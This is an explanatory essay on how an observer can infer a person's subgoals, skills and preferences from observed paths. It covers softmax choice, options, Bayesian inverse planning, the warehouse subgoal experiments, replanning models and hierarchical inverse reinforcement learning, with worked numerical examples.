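# Inferring a person's subgoals and action groupings from observed behavior

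## What does it mean to say that a person uses a task hierarchy?

People break tasks into pieces when they plan. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of turning on the stove as part of boiling water, which is itself part of cooking pasta. Some pieces are subgoals, or intermediate states that a person aims for on the way to a final goal. Others are familiar sequences of actions that the person starts and finishes as a unit. A task hierarchy is the set of pieces a person plans with, together with the rule for choosing among them. An observer sees only the person's movements and has to infer the pieces from them.

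Inferring a person's subgoals has practical uses. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) point out in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* that an assistant who has learned the subgoals of a colleague's task can recognize sooner what the colleague is doing and help with it. Knowing the subgoals also helps the assistant predict the colleague's next step. It can also help the assistant judge what the colleague is able to do, because people act with the skills they have and would think to use, which are far fewer than the movements their bodies could make.

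### A detour past the office

Suppose a woman walks from her home to the station. The shortest route is ten blocks, but she walks twelve, by way of her office. The example adapts one from *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018), in which a taxi driver reaches a landmark near his workplace by driving to work first, because he knows that route.

Her detour may reflect a skill, in that she knows the way from home to the office and from the office to the station, and joins the two routes without having worked out the direct one. It may instead reflect a preference, perhaps for the quiet street by the office or for the shop windows. Cundy and Filan also allow for preferences, by letting the driver enter up to five squares of the map without penalty, as if those squares had little traffic or the driver enjoyed them. The detour may also be a mistake. *Online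 Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again, so that an observer can attribute failures and backtracking to limited planning.

A single walk fits all three readings, which differ in what she would do in other circumstances. If a friend showed her the direct route on a map, she would probably switch to it had she only lacked the skill, but keep to her old route if she liked the street.

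Detours of this kind are common. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not take the shortest path. Manley, Addison and Cheng (2015), in *Shortest path or anchor-based route choice*, studied 677,411 routes by 2,970 London minicab drivers. The routes were on average 1.39 times as long as the shortest alternative, which matched only 39 percent of the road segments driven, and 29 percent for journeys over ten kilometers. Traffic was concentrated on a few well-known roads, and Manley and colleagues conclude that drivers plan around major features of the city, which would be a hierarchy. But many of these roads were also straight, with fewer turns, so a preference for easy driving would produce some of the same concentration. The drivers also had satellite navigation in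 their cars, so the detours alone do not show how they planned their routes.

### States, actions and softmax choice

To compare the readings, an observer needs a model of how a person makes choices. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of steps where what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. The table lists its parts and adds softmax choice.

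| Term | Formula | On the walk |
|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ ∈ S | the corner where she stands at step t |
| Primitive action | aₜ ∈ A(sₜ) | walking one block in some direction |
| Policy | π(s, a) = P(aₜ = a, given sₜ = s) | how likely she is to turn each way at each corner |
| Reward | r(s, a) = E[rₜ₊₁, given sₜ = s and aₜ = a] | −1 for every block |
| Value | V(s) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …, given sₜ = s] | the total she can expect from this corner onward |
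| Softmax choice | P(a, given s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)) | better turns are likelier, but no turn is certain |

E is the expected, or average, amount. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; on a short walk it can be 1. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The sum in the softmax formula runs over every action a′ open to her in s. β sets how closely her choices depend on value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes.

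A flat planner is a model of a person who chooses only among primitive actions. Suppose the two routes split at one corner, with no other choices along the way, and the direct route has value −10 while the route past the office has value −12. With β = 1, softmax choice sends a flat planner past the office about 12 percent of the time. If she goes that way every morning, an observer who keeps the flat model can adjust it in two ways. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability of the detour to 45 percent, but the observer then concludes that she is careless. Keeping β at 1 and adding 3 units of reward to the street by the office raises the probability to 73 percent, but the observer then concludes that she likes that street.

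Softmax choice is a crude model of error because it draws each choice independently. Someone who misremembers the map and walks confidently the wrong way for six blocks has made one mistake, but softmax choice treats it as six. The replanning models of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to representing this kind of error.

### Options

The skill reading needs a further ingredient, a unit of action that lasts longer than one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the standard one and named it an option. The word is a technical term for a skill, and does not mean a choice open to the person. An option has three parts:

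o = (I, π, ζ)

In an option, I is the set of states where it can start, π is the policy the person follows while it runs, and ζ(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. (Sutton and colleagues write β for the stopping rule, but ζ avoids confusion with the β of softmax choice.) After each step, either the option stops or the person takes another primitive action chosen by π. Once it stops, the person chooses what to do next. In Sutton and colleagues' example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open.

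A primitive action is then an option that always stops after one step. A subgoal also defines a special kind of option. If the subgoal is a state g, such as the office door, the option has ζ(g) = 1 and ζ(s) = 0 everywhere else, with a policy that leads to g as efficiently as possible. Sutton and colleagues generalize this by assigning each possible stopping state a number for how desirable it is to stop there, and looking for the policy that maximizes the reward earned along the way plus that final number. Not every option has a subgoal. Pacing up and down for ten minutes has a start, a policy and a stopping rule, but no target state.

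Above the options sits the rule for choosing among them, which Solway and colleagues call the root-level policy. In Cundy and Filan's model this rule is softmax choice again, with options in place of actions:

P(o, given s) = exp(βQ(s, o)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, o′))

They add two assumptions that together explain the detour. First, a person carries out a practiced option more reliably than she chooses at the top level. Second, the values Q already take account of the mistakes she will go on to make. Suppose she makes one wrong turn for every four right ones on unfamiliar streets, and each wrong turn adds a block out and a block back. Ten right moves then come with 2.5 wrong ones on average, so the direct route takes her 15 blocks instead of 10. The two practiced legs by way of the office take 12. At β = 1 she goes past the office about 95 percent of the time, not because she likes the street but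 because the detour is sensible given her skills.

Options save effort, but Sutton and colleagues show that the best plan a person can build from a fixed set of options may be worse than the best plan built from primitive actions. In their four-room grid, a plan that uses only options leading to the doorways can never reach a goal in the middle of a room. Cundy and Filan describe a person crossing a city who considers taking a taxi or walking but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, though it might be the fastest way. They argue that it would be wrong to infer that this person likes sitting in taxis. Their formal model does not quite capture the example because it always includes the primitive actions in the set. In the model, an unconsidered route has a low value, whereas the actual person may not think of it at all.

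### Structure in the task, the behavior and the planning

The word "hierarchical" can describe a task, a stretch of behavior or a person's planning, and it is easy to mistake evidence that one of these is hierarchical for evidence that another is.

Task structure is a fact about the world, so it can be identified without observing anyone's behavior. If a river divides a town and has only one bridge, a map shows that the bridge is a bottleneck, a state that every route between the two sides must pass through. Solway and colleagues calculate which division of a task would most help someone solve new problems in it. For a grid of rooms, the best subgoals are the doorways. In their simulations on such a grid, a learner with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned to reach a goal much faster than a flat learner, which had no such routines. A learner with routines for reaching the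 corners was much slower than the flat one. Both learners with routines used a hierarchy on the same grid, so the grid alone is not enough to determine which hierarchy a given learner has. It can still support a guess, because there is evidence that people's choices reflect task structure. Solway and colleagues' four experiments suggest that people find efficient divisions, and in a maze study summarized in *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, people choosing between two equally long paths preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of places.

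Behavior is structured when the same segments recur in the record of what someone did, with breaks between them. Such structure may be only weak evidence that the person uses a task hierarchy. A flat planner who works out every trip block by block will also cross the bridge each time, so her walks will split into a part before the bridge and a part after it.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from each step to the next, to make coffee and tea. No unit in the network stood for "add sugar" or "make coffee", yet its behavior had the nested form that psychologists had explained by such units. When the researchers degraded its internal state, it made slips like those of absent-minded people and of patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled action. They also thought that strict hierarchies fit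 daily life badly. Under a strict hierarchy, a waiter who gives three regular customers no sugar, one scoop and two scoops must have either one sugar-adding routine or several, and neither description fits well.

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied that only explicit goals and routines that drive behavior can explain people's flexibility. De Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel (2014), in *Everyday robotic action*, summarize the dispute. Someone buttering two slices of toast does not put the knife down and pick it up again between slices, and a cook can flip a pancake with a spatula or in the air. Goals explain both because they distinguish essential steps from supporting ones and allow one method to replace another. A network without goals has to learn each alternative separately. Cooper and Shallice also objected that the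 network's errors did not match people's in kind or frequency. De Kleijn and colleagues lean toward systems that behave hierarchically without a hierarchical design, and they regard the question about people as open.

They also distinguish part-whole hierarchies from causal ones. In a part-whole hierarchy, "get a pan" is just the sum of opening the cupboard, taking the pan out, putting it on the counter and closing the cupboard. It describes the behavior but cannot explain it, because a whole does not cause its parts. In a causal hierarchy, the higher level influences the lower one. For inference, saying that a person uses a task hierarchy means making the causal claim. For example, she turned left at the corner because she was on her way to the office, and with a different set of options she might have turned right.

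### The inference problem

The observer sees states and primitive actions but not options, though options affect which actions a person takes. Sutton and colleagues note that a person picking something up and a person putting it down may pass through the same intermediate state and act differently there, depending on which option is running. A flat planner with a given destination has the same turning probabilities at a corner however she got there. If a person's turns at a corner also depend on what she was in the middle of doing, the flat model doesn't capture that dependence.

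Write D for the observed states and actions, H for a hierarchy and z for a sequence of options that might lie behind D. What the observer wants is the posterior, the probability of each hierarchy in light of the behavior. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

P(D | H) = Σ P(z | H) × P(D | z), summed over every option sequence z

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hierarchy before any behavior is observed. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with this hierarchy would act as observed. Because the option sequence is hidden, the likelihood is a sum over every sequence that could have produced the behavior. Each sequence contributes the probability that the person would choose those options, multiplied by the probability that carrying them out would produce exactly the observed steps. The first of these is a product of softmax choice probabilities.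 Dividing by P(D) makes the probabilities of all the hierarchies sum to one.

Most of the work is in computing the sum. Suppose the office is halfway along the twelve-block walk and the woman has two options, "go to the office" and "go to the station", each of which can start at any corner on its own half. She may have started the first option at once, after one to five single steps, or not at all, which makes seven possibilities. The second half also has seven, so 49 option sequences fit this one short walk. Cundy and Filan warn that the number of sequences to consider grows exponentially as more places become possible destinations for options.

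An observer also needs a prior over which options a person has. Without one, the observer could give the woman an option called "do exactly what she did on Monday", which fits Monday perfectly. Cundy and Filan's prior for the taxi driver allows at most three options, each leading to one of sixteen squares near the landmarks. They reasonably assume that a driver would learn to reach those places.

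What the person wants is usually unknown too. With θ for her rewards, and assuming that skills and wants are independent beforehand, the rule becomes

P(H, θ | D) ∝ P(H) × P(θ) × Σ P(z | H, θ) × P(D | z)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and adding up over θ gives back the posterior over hierarchies. The readings of the detour now sit in one formula: the skill in H, the preference in θ, and the mistake in the β inside the softmax choices. Whatever the observer fixes in advance cannot turn up as an explanation. Nakahashi and colleagues set the cost of an action at 2, the reward at the destination at 100 and β at 6, so in their model a detour has to be either a subgoal or a slip. Cundy and Filan let the taxi driver's rewards vary, and there a detour can also mean that he likes the road.

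## How can an observer infer subgoals from the paths a person takes?

If a person takes a short route to each subgoal in turn, her path will consist of efficient stretches joined at the subgoals, even when the path as a whole is not efficient. Hierarchical inverse planning locates those joins by evaluating how sensible the observed path would be under each possible list of subgoals and weighing the lists by Bayes' rule. Nakahashi and colleagues built such a model and tested it in an imaginary warehouse.

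The warehouse has three delivery points and nine items in three rows of three. Each job has one delivery point and one or more item lists. A list names at most one item from each row. For each delivery, a scheduler picks one of the job's lists, and the worker collects those items on the way to the delivery point. The observer sees the path but not the list. Workers may also pick up extra items that add no steps to their path, so collecting an item does not prove it was on the list.

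### Scoring a path against a list

Take a path s, made up of squares s₁, s₂ and so on, and a candidate list g, with the delivery point as its last entry. The observer follows the path until it reaches the first entry and cuts it there, then follows it to the second entry and cuts again, up to the delivery point. If the path misses an entry or reaches the entries in the wrong order, the list has probability zero. Otherwise the likelihood is

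P(s | g) = Πₘ Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, gₘ)

where m runs over the stretches and t over the steps within each stretch. Every factor is a softmax choice probability, with Q worked out as if the current subgoal gₘ were the only thing the worker wanted. A step in the first stretch therefore counts as good if it leads toward the first item, even if it leads away from the delivery point.

Each entry in the list acts as an option that ends at its subgoal, and the list fixes the order of the options. Once the observer assumes a list, there is only one way to divide the path into segments, which removes much of the difficulty of inferring hidden option sequences.

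### Detours and coincidences

A detour can be strong evidence of a subgoal. Suppose the delivery point is four squares straight up from a worker, who can move up, left or right and loses 2 points per step. An item is two squares up in the next column. The worker steps sideways, goes up two squares to the item, steps back and goes up two more, taking six steps instead of four.

If the item is not on the list, the sideways step wastes 4 points, because the worker must also step back. Under softmax choice with Nakahashi and colleagues' β of 6, the probability of such a step is about e⁻²⁴, or one in 26 billion. If the item is on the list, every step is efficient, and the whole path has a probability of about 1/4 because the worker only has to choose twice between two equally good moves. The path is therefore about 50 billion times as likely if the item is on the list.

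If the item is instead on the straight line, the worker walks the same four squares whether or not the item is on the list, so the path is no evidence either way.

Many real cases fall in between, because there are several equally short routes. Suppose the delivery point is two squares up and two across, and the item stands at the corner where a worker would arrive by going across first. A worker with no item to collect, who chooses at random whenever both directions are equally short, passes that corner one time in four. A worker who needs the item always passes it. One walk past the corner favors the hypothesis that the worker needs the item by only four to one, but eight in a row favor it by about 65,000 to one. Repeated walks can therefore make up for the lack of a detour if the worker had other equally short routes. If every efficient route passes the item, more walks of the same kind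 do not help, as a later section proves.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) state in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* that, in general, a detour is evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. If a pallet blocks the middle aisle, the six-step path is just the way round it and isn't evidence for a subgoal.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how careful the observer assumes the worker to be. With β = 2, the same detour favors the item by about 6,000 to one instead of 50 billion to one, which is still strong evidence. But an observer who overestimates β will mistake slips for subgoals.

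### How many lists does the job have?

An observer who sees several paths does not know how many lists of subgoals produced them. One list may explain all eight paths, or each path may have its own. Nakahashi and colleagues leave the number open by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of lists but favors a small number.

The usual way to describe this prior is the Chinese restaurant process, in which paths are like customers and everyone at a table shares one list. Before looking at a path's details, the observer assigns it to an existing list with probability n / (N − 1 + α), where N is the total number of paths and n is how many of the others already belong to that list. The path gets a new list with probability α / (N − 1 + α). Nakahashi and colleagues set α at 0.015, which gives eight paths a prior probability of about 96 percent of all sharing one list. When a path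 gets a new list, every possible list is equally likely beforehand.

An earlier model, which *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016) summarizes, uses the same restaurant prior to group single moments of behavior, each a state and the action taken there, and gives each group one subgoal. Nakahashi and colleagues group whole journeys, so they can represent a job that a worker does in two different ways. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues look within each journey, like the earlier model, arguing that subgoals can explain even a single path more compactly piece by piece than as a whole.

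### The Gibbs sampler

There are far too many ways of grouping paths and assigning lists to compare them all. Nakahashi and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which changes one part of a guess at a time while holding the rest fixed. In the long run it visits each complete guess about as often as that guess is probable. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Give each path a list of its own, drawn at random from the lists that could explain it, with better explanations more likely.
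2. Take one path out of its group. Give each list in use a weight equal to the number of other paths in its group times the probability of this path under that list. Give a new list a weight equal to α times the path's average probability over all possible lists. Draw one of these alternatives in proportion to the weights, and if it is a new list, draw its items as in step 1. Do the same for every path.
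3. For each group, draw a fresh list in proportion to how well it explains all the group's paths together.
4. Record the lists in use and return to step 2.

Nakahashi and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds, with the first 1,000 as a warm-up. They estimated the probability that a list belongs to the job as the share of rounds in which the list appeared.

In step 2, the assumed error rate, set by β, determines whether one unusual path counts as a second way of doing the job. Suppose seven workers have walked straight up to the delivery point and share one list, and the eighth makes the two-step detour. Three rows of three items allow 63 lists. Suppose only one of them explains the eighth path well, giving it a probability of 1/4. A new list then has a weight of 0.015 × 1/63 × 1/4, or about 0.00006. At β = 6, the old list has a weight of only about 0.00000000003, so the sampler almost always opens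 a new list. At β = 2, the old list has a weight of about 0.0003, so the sampler usually keeps it and counts the detour as a slip.

The average in step 2 is easy to compute over 63 lists. With ten rows, there would be more than a million lists, and Nakahashi and colleagues recommend approximations for large environments.

### Comparison with human observers

In their first experiment, Nakahashi and colleagues compared the model's judgments with those of 29 adults in the United States, recruited online. The participants learned the warehouse rules and then saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs. For each job, they judged how many lists there were and which items were on them. Each job had one or two lists. On some paths the workers made a detour for an item, while on others every item lay on a shortest route.

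For each possible list, the researchers compared the share of participants who chose it with the probability that the model gave it. The correlation was 0.973. Three simpler models did much worse:

| Model | How it finds lists | Correlation with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric subgoal model | scores lists by planning and prefers to reuse them across paths | 0.973 |
| Independent | scores lists by planning, but treats each path separately | 0.644 |
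| Copy | takes the longest list that fits each path | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | counts the share of paths that pass all the items on a list | 0.267 |

The gap between the top two rows suggests that people pool evidence across paths. For one job, every path detoured to pass item 5, but each also passed at least one other item. Participants and the full model both inferred a single list containing only item 5, while the other models added unnecessary lists. For another job, every path was a shortest route to the delivery point. Participants still inferred two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, apparently because the workers passed those items too often to be a coincidence. The full model inferred the same two lists.

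Correlation may somewhat overstate how well all four models perform. Most possible lists for a job are ones hardly anyone would choose, and a model's correlation rises when it gives them a probability near zero. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, avoided correlation in a similar study for this reason. But the other three models had the same advantage, so it does not explain why the full model did so much better.

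A larger limitation is that the experiment only compares the model's inferences with those of people watching a worker, and both could be wrong. The researchers designed the jobs themselves, so there was no worker with a plan in mind. They had also told participants that workers follow lists and pick up extra items only when doing so adds no steps, which is close to what the model assumes. In a real warehouse, a worker might walk down an aisle to talk to a friend, and both the model and the observers could wrongly infer that she meant to collect an item there.

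### A simulated helper

Nakahashi and colleagues used a simulation so that the true subgoals would be known. A simulated worker picks a delivery point and one of its lists at random, then takes an optimal path. A simulated helper, who has seen some earlier paths, watches the start of the new one. The helper stands near the third row and tries to infer which item the worker will need from it. Once one item is probable enough, the helper announces it and goes to fetch it, and the worker drops it from the route. Each step lowers the worker's score, so a good guess by the helper leads to a higher score.

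The researchers varied the number of earlier paths and tried every combination of items in three kinds of job, where each delivery point had one list with one item, one list with two items, or two lists with one item each. The helper that used the full model needed only a few paths to score almost as well as a helper that was given the true lists, and with more than two paths its results were stable from run to run. Helpers that used the rival models generally scored lower and varied more, because their conclusions depended heavily on which paths they were given.

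Inferring subgoals is probably harder with real people than these numbers suggest. The simulated workers never made a mistake, and the helper already knew what kinds of list were possible. The helper also didn't need to get the whole list right, since it only had to fetch an item from the third row. The good scores after a few paths show that the inference works when its assumptions hold.

Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios extremely simplistic and single out the assumption, built into the Dirichlet process, that the chance of using a list depends on how often it has come up before and not on how efficient it is. But a person who knows two ways to do a job would often pick the one that is shorter from where she is.

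### Plans that a person revises on the way

If a worker walks down an aisle and turns back, this model can explain the detour only by a subgoal at the far end or a series of slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use replanning models, which can instead explain the detour by limited planning. They call their inference method sequential inverse plan search.

In these models, a person searches a limited number of future situations and makes a partial plan to reach a promising one. She searches again when the plan runs out or does not cover what has happened. The amount of search varies at random, and very short and very long searches are unlikely.

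The observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a final goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the observer extends only the plans that have run out of steps. Guesses that predicted the observation gain weight, and from time to time copies of good guesses replace bad ones. The observer can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early, or rewrite a guessed plan from about the point where it diverged from the person's actual path. Using partial plans saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to solve the whole task for every possible goal.

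Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the method with mazes that contain locked doors, single-use keys, and three gems. In one maze, the player picks up a key, sets off, and goes back for a second key. Only the blue gem requires that second key, and the algorithm switches its inference to the blue gem when the player turns back. A softmax model still assigns a high probability to the yellow gem because it treats undoing earlier steps as ordinary noise. In another maze, the player uses a key on the first door toward the blue gem without realizing that the route needs two other keys, and gets stuck. The algorithm still infers the correct gem.

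In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such paths and judged which gem the player was after. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the algorithm's and 0.51 with the softmax model's. Like the warehouse result, this small study compares a model's inferences with those of observers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm could infer players' actual goals, using the moves of five people whose goals were known. Given three-quarters of the moves, it ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73 percent of the time in a task of building words from lettered blocks, which had five.

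The model recovered only the final goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they treat goals as final and do not model a hierarchy of them. The places where partial plans end may look like subgoals, but they depend on how far ahead the person happened to plan that time. If she went by way of her office because her planning stopped there, the stopping point should shift when she starts from somewhere else or has more time to think. If the office is one of her regular subgoals, it should appear repeatedly in her paths. An observer would need to see several trips to tell the two apart, and neither model was built to make that comparison.

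### Goals that are not on a list

As tested, both methods start from a fixed set of possibilities. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* deals with cases where there are too many possibilities to check. People watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word, which could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Each of the 16 scenarios had between 145 and 807 possible words.

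The model proposes possible goals based on the subgoals a person has already reached. If the stack reads "ink", the model might propose "pink". It then tests the proposal with inverse planning. If the person's next move is to put a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling that word would not cover a block she needed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the guesses of 100 participants with the model's, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when two sets of guesses match exactly. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it stored, and its score was highest with two. A model that checked every possible word scored 0.31, and one that completed partial words without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small. The guesses of two groups of participants overlapped by 0.44, so the combined model misses part of what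 people do.

Here the subgoals are clues to the final goal, and the observer can see the partial word without having to infer it. The same idea could still help when subgoals are hidden. An observer facing a million item lists could consider only the lists that the path brings to mind, and test those by planning.

### Language models, bodies and robots

Much of the inverse-planning work of 2025 and 2026 uses a language model to generate hypotheses, usually about final goals. *AutoToM* (2025) uses language models to automate Bayesian inverse planning about beliefs and goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a kitchen robot that combines what a person says with what she does. If she asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, a language model lists dishes that fit, and the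 robot asks about the sauce if it is still too uncertain about the dish. The robot infers which dish she is making, but not how she divides up the cooking.

A model can use a hierarchy of subgoals without inferring it. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) give the observer a complete description of how each meal breaks down into smaller tasks, and the observer infers only which of more than 1,000 meals the cook is preparing. When the observer had seen every action so far, its top guess was right 10.5 percent of the time a fifth of the way through and 80.3 percent of the time four-fifths of the way through.

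*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains behavior with short programs instead of goals. A language model writes programs that could have produced the observed behavior, such as one that carries every toy to a chair, and the method uses Bayes' rule to weigh them. In a grid world, the method predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did. Such a program could contain something like an option, but predicting the next action well does not show that the person organizes her behavior the way the program does.

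Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, add a body and simple physics to the model of the person. Sixty participants saw someone begin to rearrange a stack of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person wanted, or saw the final arrangement and judged which first action the person took. The model's output had a correlation of 0.88 with their judgments. The model infers goals and actions from a fixed set of basic movements and does not infer subgoals. But the person's body still matters for inferring subgoals, because it affects which routes count as detours. Shah and colleagues mention a person in a wheelchair, whose route must account for the terrain. An observer who assumed she could climb stairs might mistake a ramp for a subgoal.

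*Rational Inverse Reasoning* infers subgoals from demonstrations in which a person operates a robot. A model that handles both images and text proposes programs that might describe the demonstration. Each program specifies goals, subgoals in order, and constraints such as keeping a mug upright. A planner then looks for other ways to satisfy the same program and checks whether the demonstration was a sensible choice among them. The method also favors programs that explain otherwise surprising details. For example, if few of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep the mug upright throughout, a demonstration that does so supports the constraint.

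Zandonati and colleagues tried this with a robot arm on four long tidying and sorting tasks. Human judges found that the program inferred from one demonstration matched the demonstrator's intention on three of the four tasks. Without the planner's scores, it matched on none. In simpler simulated tasks that involved moving objects to places, the inferred programs produced the right behavior in new scenes 30 percent of the time after one demonstration and 59 percent after three. For tasks with conditions or counting, they did so 24 percent of the time after three demonstrations.

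Of these studies, this one comes closest to checking inferred subgoals against what a person actually intended. However, its demonstrators were carrying out a set task in order to teach it, so the judges had a definite intention to compare the inferred subgoals with. Guesses about the private subgoals of someone going about her day are harder to check.

If everyone has to pass through a bottleneck, their paths cannot show whether it is also a subgoal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) handles such cases by asking the person. It treats bottlenecks as possible subgoals that she has in mind but has not mentioned, finds which of them can be achieved together, and plans a series of questions to learn which ones she wants.

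## How can skills and aims be inferred together?

The observer in the warehouse knew how much the worker minded each step and valued each delivery, and had to infer only her subgoals. Usually an observer must also infer what the person wants, and that estimate depends on what the observer assumes about her skills.

Cundy and Filan infer skills and aims together. Their method extends Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates how probable the observed behavior would be under each possible reward function and normally assumes a flat planner. They instead model a person who makes softmax choices among options, including primitive actions. Unlike the warehouse item lists, which came with the job, this hierarchy is the person's own, used as a shortcut in planning.

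If the observer knows the hierarchy H, the joint posterior given earlier reduces to one for the rewards θ alone:

P(θ | D, H) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(z | H, θ) × P(D | z)

D is again the observed path, and the sum runs over every option sequence z that could have produced it. An observer who does not know H sums the joint posterior over the hierarchies.

### A three-step path by hand

Take again the woman who walks to the station by way of her office, and suppose the office is three blocks up the street from her home. At home, and at both corners on the way, she could turn off toward the station instead. The observer sees her walk all three blocks. She has one option, "go to the office", which can start at any of these three places and always runs to the end. Suppose also that every block costs her the same, and that at each place softmax choice gives the option a probability of 0.8, a single block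 up the street 0.1, and everything else 0.1. Four option sequences could have produced the walk:

| Option sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| the option at once | 0.8 |
| one single block, then the option | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| two single blocks, then the option | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| three single blocks | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

The likelihood of the walk is their sum, 0.889.

If she likes the street, so that walking its blocks carries no penalty for her, she will turn off less often. Suppose the three probabilities are then 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so the sum is 0.941. A flat planner has to find every turn of the longer route herself and allow for wrong ones. Suppose that at each place she continues up the street with probability 0.2 if all blocks carry the same penalty, and 0.8 if she likes the street. She can only walk the three blocks as single steps, so the probability of the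 whole sequence is 0.2³ = 0.008 in the first case and 0.8³ = 0.512 in the second.

| Likelihood of the walk | Every block costs the same | She likes the street |
|---|---|---|
| She has the option | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| She is a flat planner | 0.008 | 0.512 |

If both rewards were equally likely beforehand, an observer who assumes a flat planner is now 98 percent sure that she likes the street, while one who knows about the option is only 51 percent sure. An observer who started with all four combinations equally likely ends up 78 percent sure that she has the option and 62 percent sure that she likes the street. Watching the same walk again would be a slow way to find out whether she likes the street, because if she has the option, she behaves nearly the same way under either reward. Trips to other places would be more informative, since someone who likes the street should also use it when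 the office is no help.

### Adding up the sequences without listing them

Cundy and Filan's procedure lists the sequences of options one by one. At each state along the path, it takes every sequence that reaches that state and extends it with each option that could have produced the next stretch, so the lists grow exponentially. Cundy and Filan consider dropping improbable sequences, but warn that this is safe only if the observer has great confidence in the model of the person.

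For a fixed set of options there is no need to drop anything. Once an option has stopped, the person's next choice depends only on the state she is in, and not on which options brought her there. The observer can therefore pool all the sequences that reach a state into one running total. This is a forward recursion:

F(0) = 1

F(j) = Σ F(i) × P(o | sᵢ) × E(o, i, j), summed over every earlier step i and every option o

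E(o, i, j) is the probability that option o, started at state sᵢ, produces exactly the observed steps from i to j and then stops. F(n), the total at the end of an n-step path, is the path's likelihood. On the three-block walk, F(1) is 0.1 and F(2) is 0.01, because only single-block moves end at the two corners. Then F(3) = 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.889, as before.

A path of n steps has n(n + 1)/2 pairs of i and j, so the work is on the order of n² × (number of options). With 20 steps and 150 options, the sum has at most 31,500 terms. There are 524,288 ways to cut 20 steps into stretches, even without counting which option produced each stretch. Cundy and Filan's procedure can compute the sum with its existing loops if each list is replaced with a total and the softmax probabilities are multiplied in along the way. If the observer sees only the beginning of a trip, the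 last option may still be running, so the final total has to include it without requiring it to stop.

### The search over option sets

The recursion handles one set of options and one reward function at a time. Each combination needs its own values Q, because an option's value depends on the rewards and on what else the person can do. Solving for these values took far more computation than any other part of Cundy and Filan's larger experiment.

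The main obstacle is the number of possible hierarchies. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so with |A| actions and |S| states there are |A| to the power |S| such policies. (Cundy and Filan print this formula with the base and exponent swapped.) A grid of 25 squares with four directions has about 10¹⁵ policies, whereas the swapped formula gives only 390,625. A person's skills might be any subset of these policies, so the number of possible hierarchies is 2 raised to the number of policies, even before allowing for different places to start and stop.

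Cundy and Filan explore the combinations by sampling. At each step, the sampler proposes a guess about the rewards and options that is close to its current guess, and computes the new values starting from the old ones. If the new guess is more probable, the sampler always moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new guess's probability to the old one's. In the long run it visits guesses in proportion to their probability, as the Gibbs sampler does. The method works only for small problems, and Cundy and Filan had to restrict theirs severely.

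### The taxi driver

Cundy and Filan's driver works on a five-by-five grid, picking up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivering them to a landmark. Each move has a reward of −1, a failed pickup or drop-off −10, and a delivery +20. Up to five squares can be entered without the move penalty, but the observer does not know which, leaving 68,406 possible sets. Cundy and Filan give a figure of 6.7 million because they count each set once for every order of its squares. The prior allows up to three options drawn from 16 destinations, or 697 option sets. Pairing these with the possible sets of squares gives about 48 million combinations of options and rewards.

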